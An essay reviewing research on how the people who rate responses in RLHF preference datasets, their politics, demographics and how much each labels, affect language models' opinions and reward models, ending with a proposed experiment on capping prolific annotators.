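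Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared language models with the US public. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's American Trends Panel and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer. They compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

Their similarity score accounts for how far apart two answers are. Suppose a question has four options from "a great deal" to "not at all", everyone in a group picks the first, and the model always picks the second. The model is one step away out of a maximum of three, so it scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. If it always picked the last option, it would score 0. The table gives average scores for davinci, an OpenAI model trained only to predict text, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback.

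| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people among models trained on feedback. The shift is relative in this pair of models, since the one with feedback training resembled every group less, but its resemblance to liberals fell least. It also gave one-sided answers, such as an approval rating above 99% for Joe Biden, which is consistent with how training on a reward model can turn a modest lead into near-certainty. Its political lean varied by topic, and it gave conservative answers on religion.

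The companies had published too little about these models for a clean before-and-after comparison. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) tested three base models, and a version of each with further training, on Pew questions about economics. The base models were consistently better at emulation, which means answering as the public does. The versions with further training were generally better at estimation, which means stating what share of people would give each answer. This supports the finding that further training makes a model's own answers less like the public's, but the comparison doesn't test whether those answers move closer to those of liberals.

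### Why a resemblance does not prove a cause

If a chatbot answers political questions much as educated liberals do, and most of its annotators were educated liberals, the annotators may be responsible. But the model could also have learned those views from the text it was trained on before anyone compared its responses. The developer's instructions may have told annotators what to reward. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) argues that bias in crowdsourced data starts in the instructions annotators receive. Or the responses may all have leaned the same way, leaving annotators little choice. Demographic groups overlap, so anything that makes a model sound more educated may also bring it closer to the views of wealthier people.

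*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) measured models' political leanings on issues from US Supreme Court cases and found no significant correlation with the leanings of their post-training data. The paper reports this side check in a footnote, and the result is weak evidence that annotators have no influence, but it does show that one can't assume a model's politics follow from its post-training data.

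Different feedback datasets can reward opposite traits. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven datasets. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to break down the difference between two responses into a few recurring features, such as "uses lists" or "refuses the request". They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

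On the public leaderboard Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, going along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the predicted win rate by 14 points. Flippant jokes raised it on Reddit and Arena but lowered it in Anthropic's data. A developer who mixes these datasets may therefore be training on contradictory preferences.

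The contradictions don't show that the annotators had different values, because the same person might vote differently in the two settings. Arena's visitors ask their own questions and may resent a refusal, while Anthropic asked its workers to judge some responses on harmlessness.

In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability had a predicted win rate 34 points lower than others. Movva and colleagues read the conversations and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the person had asked. The annotators may still have cared about the environment, since 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model could learn to penalise responses that emphasise sustainability even where it is relevant, giving the finished system a bias that few of its annotators shared.

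### Training on one group's feedback at a time

An experiment can rule out many of these explanations by keeping the material the same and changing only the people who rate it. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five responses from a shared pool, all to prompts about gender. The researchers then trained separate copies of seven language models on feedback from different groups, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared.

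Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. The paper also describes these differences as roughly three to five percentage points. They were consistent across the seven models, and training on one quality did not significantly change the other.

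These results are the best evidence here that the choice of annotators affects a trained model. They also show that a model need not resemble its annotators in any simple way. Conservatives gave the original responses higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberals did, yet training on liberals' ratings produced the more emotionally aware models. The liberals' stricter ratings may have pushed the models further from their starting point.

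GPT-4o-mini scored the results and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. More importantly, everyone in the study did the same small amount of work, so the experiment shows what happens when one group replaces another, but not what happens when a few members of a group do most of the labelling.

### Resampling the people who choose

Researchers can also change whose answers count without training a model. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues did this with PRISM by repeatedly drawing 100 participants at random and ranking the dataset's 21 AI models by those participants' ratings. The rankings varied so much that any of the top ten models could plausibly rank highly. Rankings also changed with participants' location. When only US participants were counted, palm-2 fell four places, and when only participants in Africa were counted, mistral-7b rose seven.

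Another test measured how well a small sample's favourite model suited a wider population. The samples were of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from PRISM's representative US and UK groups. The smaller the sample, the more likely it was to pick a model that the wider population rated lower. This is relevant to concentrated datasets because even a large workforce can have an effective number of annotators in the same range if a few people do most of the labelling. For Anthropic's early assistant, for instance, the effective number was at most 31.

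The make-up of the sample had a separate effect. Models chosen by 100 American men tended to serve the US population less well than models chosen by 100 people from the representative sample. Models chosen by 100 white Americans appeared to serve the population slightly better on average but served non-white people worse, so an average can hide a loss to a minority. Even the most popular model in the US sample won at most 45% of the time when a participant saw it alongside three others.

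These tests involve choosing between finished models, so they don't capture how training can exaggerate a small lead. They also show the effect of a small or unrepresentative sample but not what very active participants would choose, because PRISM's six-conversation quota kept anyone from becoming very active.

### Changing a limited number of votes

A small, consistent set of comparisons can have a large effect on a reward model. Movva and colleagues trained one on Arena votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, where guessing would get 25% of the safety questions right. The model got 8.9% right, because Arena's voters had so often preferred a harmful answer to a refusal. When the researchers reversed the 1,000 votes that most strongly reflected this preference, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, and accuracy on other subjects did not fall significantly.

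The same kind of relabelling also changed Arena's leaderboard. Arena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess in which a 50-point lead means an expected win rate of about 57%. After the relabelling, the ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick dropped five ranks.

One person could cast 1,000 votes, since the busiest annotator in Community Alignment may have made almost that many comparisons. But the researchers picked the votes they reversed because they were the most extreme on a single feature, and reversing 1,000 votes from one ordinary user would presumably have much less effect. They didn't investigate whether a few very active visitors had cast most of the votes against refusals, so it's unclear whether a cap on votes per person could have prevented the problem.

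### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when only the more consistent annotators count. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they calculated

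inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance of the same number of their ratings chosen at random

A value near 1 means that a person's ratings within a theme vary as much as their ratings of unrelated requests. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Filtering out the less consistent half would therefore make the combined judgment stricter as well as less noisy. The 13 points are the gap between the halves, although the abstract presents them as the shift that filtering causes. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, filtering would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

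The paper's main result is that, for 18.6% of requests, filtering reverses the majority verdict on whether the request is harmful. To simulate a small annotation project, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five people. Compared with panels from the whole group, panels from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 requests, and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. Panels from randomly chosen halves would have been a useful comparison, since some borderline verdicts might change whenever the pool does.

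It is also debatable whether the stricter verdicts are better. Someone who considers one privacy request harmless and another dangerous will have a high inconsistency score, even if both judgments are sound. No demographic or psychological trait predicted inconsistency well, so a developer couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting different people. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say it is an open question whether the filtering would improve one.

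### What the equal-weighting check covers

The same paper contains a rare calculation that gives every annotator equal weight, and the result hardly changed. This is not evidence that very active annotators don't matter.

The calculation uses 44 cases from PRISM in which someone rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers sorted the cases by likely cause and averaged the gap between scores, first weighting every case equally and then every annotator equally.

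| Probable cause | Cases | Average gap, cases equal | Average gap, annotators equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | 36.5 | 36.8 |
| Preference made up on the spot | 14 | 33.1 | 33.5 |
| Confusion or a problem with the task | 4 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| All cases | 44 | 35.0 | 33.2 |

No category average changed by as much as a point, though the overall average changed by 1.8 points. The check shows that a few people with many contradictory ratings did not produce the category averages. It does not measure how often people contradict themselves, because it included only cases with a gap of at least 15 points. It also does not show which responses would win if everyone had equal weight, or how a reward model would change. PRISM's quota also limited how unequal the weights could be.

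### Keeping disagreement in the data

Caps and equal weights per person are the simplest corrections for concentration, but researchers have tested other remedies more thoroughly. One is to change how developers combine several people's ratings of the same response. Ali and colleagues combined toxicity ratings in five ways, trained models on the results, and measured how much each method reduced toxicity compared with no training.

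| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote was 0.084, more than twice the effect of replacing men's ratings with women's. Requiring unanimity did worst, no doubt partly because people disagreed on roughly 85% of the responses, which left little data. Averaging worked nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it left only one rating per response.

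This correction can't help when only one person has judged each pair, as is common in preference data. It also doesn't limit anyone's total influence, because it keeps every rating, including the thousands that a prolific annotator might give.

### Modelling people separately

Another approach is to predict each annotator's judgment and then decide how to combine the predictions. In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a developer chooses the make-up of a jury, and the system predicts how its members would vote. A person's influence then depends on their place in the jury rather than on how many labels they supplied. Ali and colleagues credit this kind of modelling with recovering minority views that majority voting loses. But the developer must decide who belongs on the jury, and predictions for someone who labelled very little will be unreliable.

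Movva and colleagues tested a limited version of this on Community Alignment. They fitted a general model to the less active half of the annotators, then used up to 16 conversations from each of the more active annotators to learn how strongly that person preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, the feature on which people differed most. About 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs, against the general trend. Adjusting for this preference improved predictions of the active annotators' other choices by up to 1.1% on AUC, a standard measure of predictive accuracy.

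That gain is small, but it came from adjusting a single feature. The researchers chose formatting because adapting to each person's politics could create echo chambers. They could also have measured how much the preferences of active and occasional annotators differed if they had fitted a general model to the active half as well.

More detailed models need more data. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trains a separate add-on to a language model for each annotator. It teaches the add-on to favour that person's annotation over others' annotations of the same item, so it needs items that several people have judged. A project with thousands of annotators would also need thousands of add-ons, which would be awkward.

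### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF aims to stop a large group from drowning out a small one. It trains a separate reward model for each group and then trains the language model to make the worst-off group as satisfied as possible:

maximise, over possible language models, the minimum over groups of (the group's expected reward − λ × KL)

As in ordinary RLHF, λ sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The number of labels from a group no longer sets the group's weight directly, but it still affects how accurately the group's reward model captures its preferences. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) reran a MaxMin experiment on film reviews in which a simulated majority wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. The method served the two groups about equally well only once the minority's share of the data reached about 20%.

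In the earlier example of 100 annotators, the 90 occasional ones supplied exactly 20% of the labels, so they would be a minority in the data despite being most of the people. If their share were any smaller, MaxMin might work poorly for them.

Mukherjee and colleagues' own method, SharedRep-RLHF, uses the whole dataset to learn features that all the groups share, then learns how much weight each group gives them, so a small group needs fewer labels of its own. The table shows the minority's average score under each method on film reviews and school mathematics problems. A model trained with perfect knowledge of the groups' preferences scored 0.81 on the reviews and 0.41 on the mathematics.

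| Minority's share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

SharedRep did better whenever the minority supplied 10% of the data or less. On the mathematics task, it did slightly worse at 15% and 20%, perhaps because a group with enough data of its own gains little from sharing. MaxMin's mathematics scores also rose and fell as the minority grew, so group size can't be the only cause of the differences.

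The groups in these experiments were simulated with fixed tastes, and the method was given the group that made each comparison. Real annotators have no such labels. Sorting them by age or politics would not help if the busiest annotators differed from others of the same age and politics. Protecting the worst-off group may also make most people much less satisfied with the finished model in exchange for a small improvement among a few.

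### A direct test that public data would allow

None of these studies compares an ordinary reward model with one trained after capping or removing the most active annotators' contributions. Someone may have run that test without attracting much notice. The Community Alignment dataset identifies which comparisons came from the same person, so anyone could run it now.

The researcher would first set aside some annotators entirely, including both active and occasional ones, to use as a test group. Geva and colleagues' results show why whole people need to be set aside, since a model can do well on new examples from a familiar person without having learned anything general. The researcher would then train reward models on the remaining people's data in several ways:

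- with every comparison counted equally
- with every annotator counted equally
- with a cap of, say, 20 comparisons per person
- without the most active 10% of annotators
- without a random set of annotators who made the same total number of comparisons as that 10%

The last version is needed because removing active people also removes a lot of data. A further control for the cap would delete the same number of comparisons at random. The researcher would measure how accurately each model predicted the test group's choices, averaging by person so that active people didn't dominate the test as well. It would also help to count how often two models picked different winners, and to compare that with how often two models differ when trained identically from different random starting points.

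Community Alignment's work was probably divided fairly evenly among its annotators, so a null result there might not apply to a dataset like Anthropic's. The researcher could make the split more uneven by taking 64 comparisons each from 20 people and two each from 160 others. The 20 would then supply 80% of the 1,600 comparisons, and the effective number of annotators would be 31. A balanced version would take about nine comparisons from each of the same 180 people.

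The median annotator made 67 comparisons, so more than half of the workforce made the 64 needed to fill one of the 20 busy places. In some runs, the researcher would choose the 20 at random from all of these annotators, and in others from only the most active 10%. The first set of runs would show the effect of relying on a few people, whoever they are. A consistent difference between the two sets would show that the most active annotators have distinctive preferences that affect the model.

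A set of 1,600 comparisons is small for training a neural reward model, so a simpler model based on features like those Movva and colleagues identified might work better at first. The researcher would also need to use data from only one country, so that changing the mix of people didn't also change the mix of languages. Subject matter is harder to control because annotators started their own conversations, and removing a prolific annotator also removes the topics they liked to discuss.
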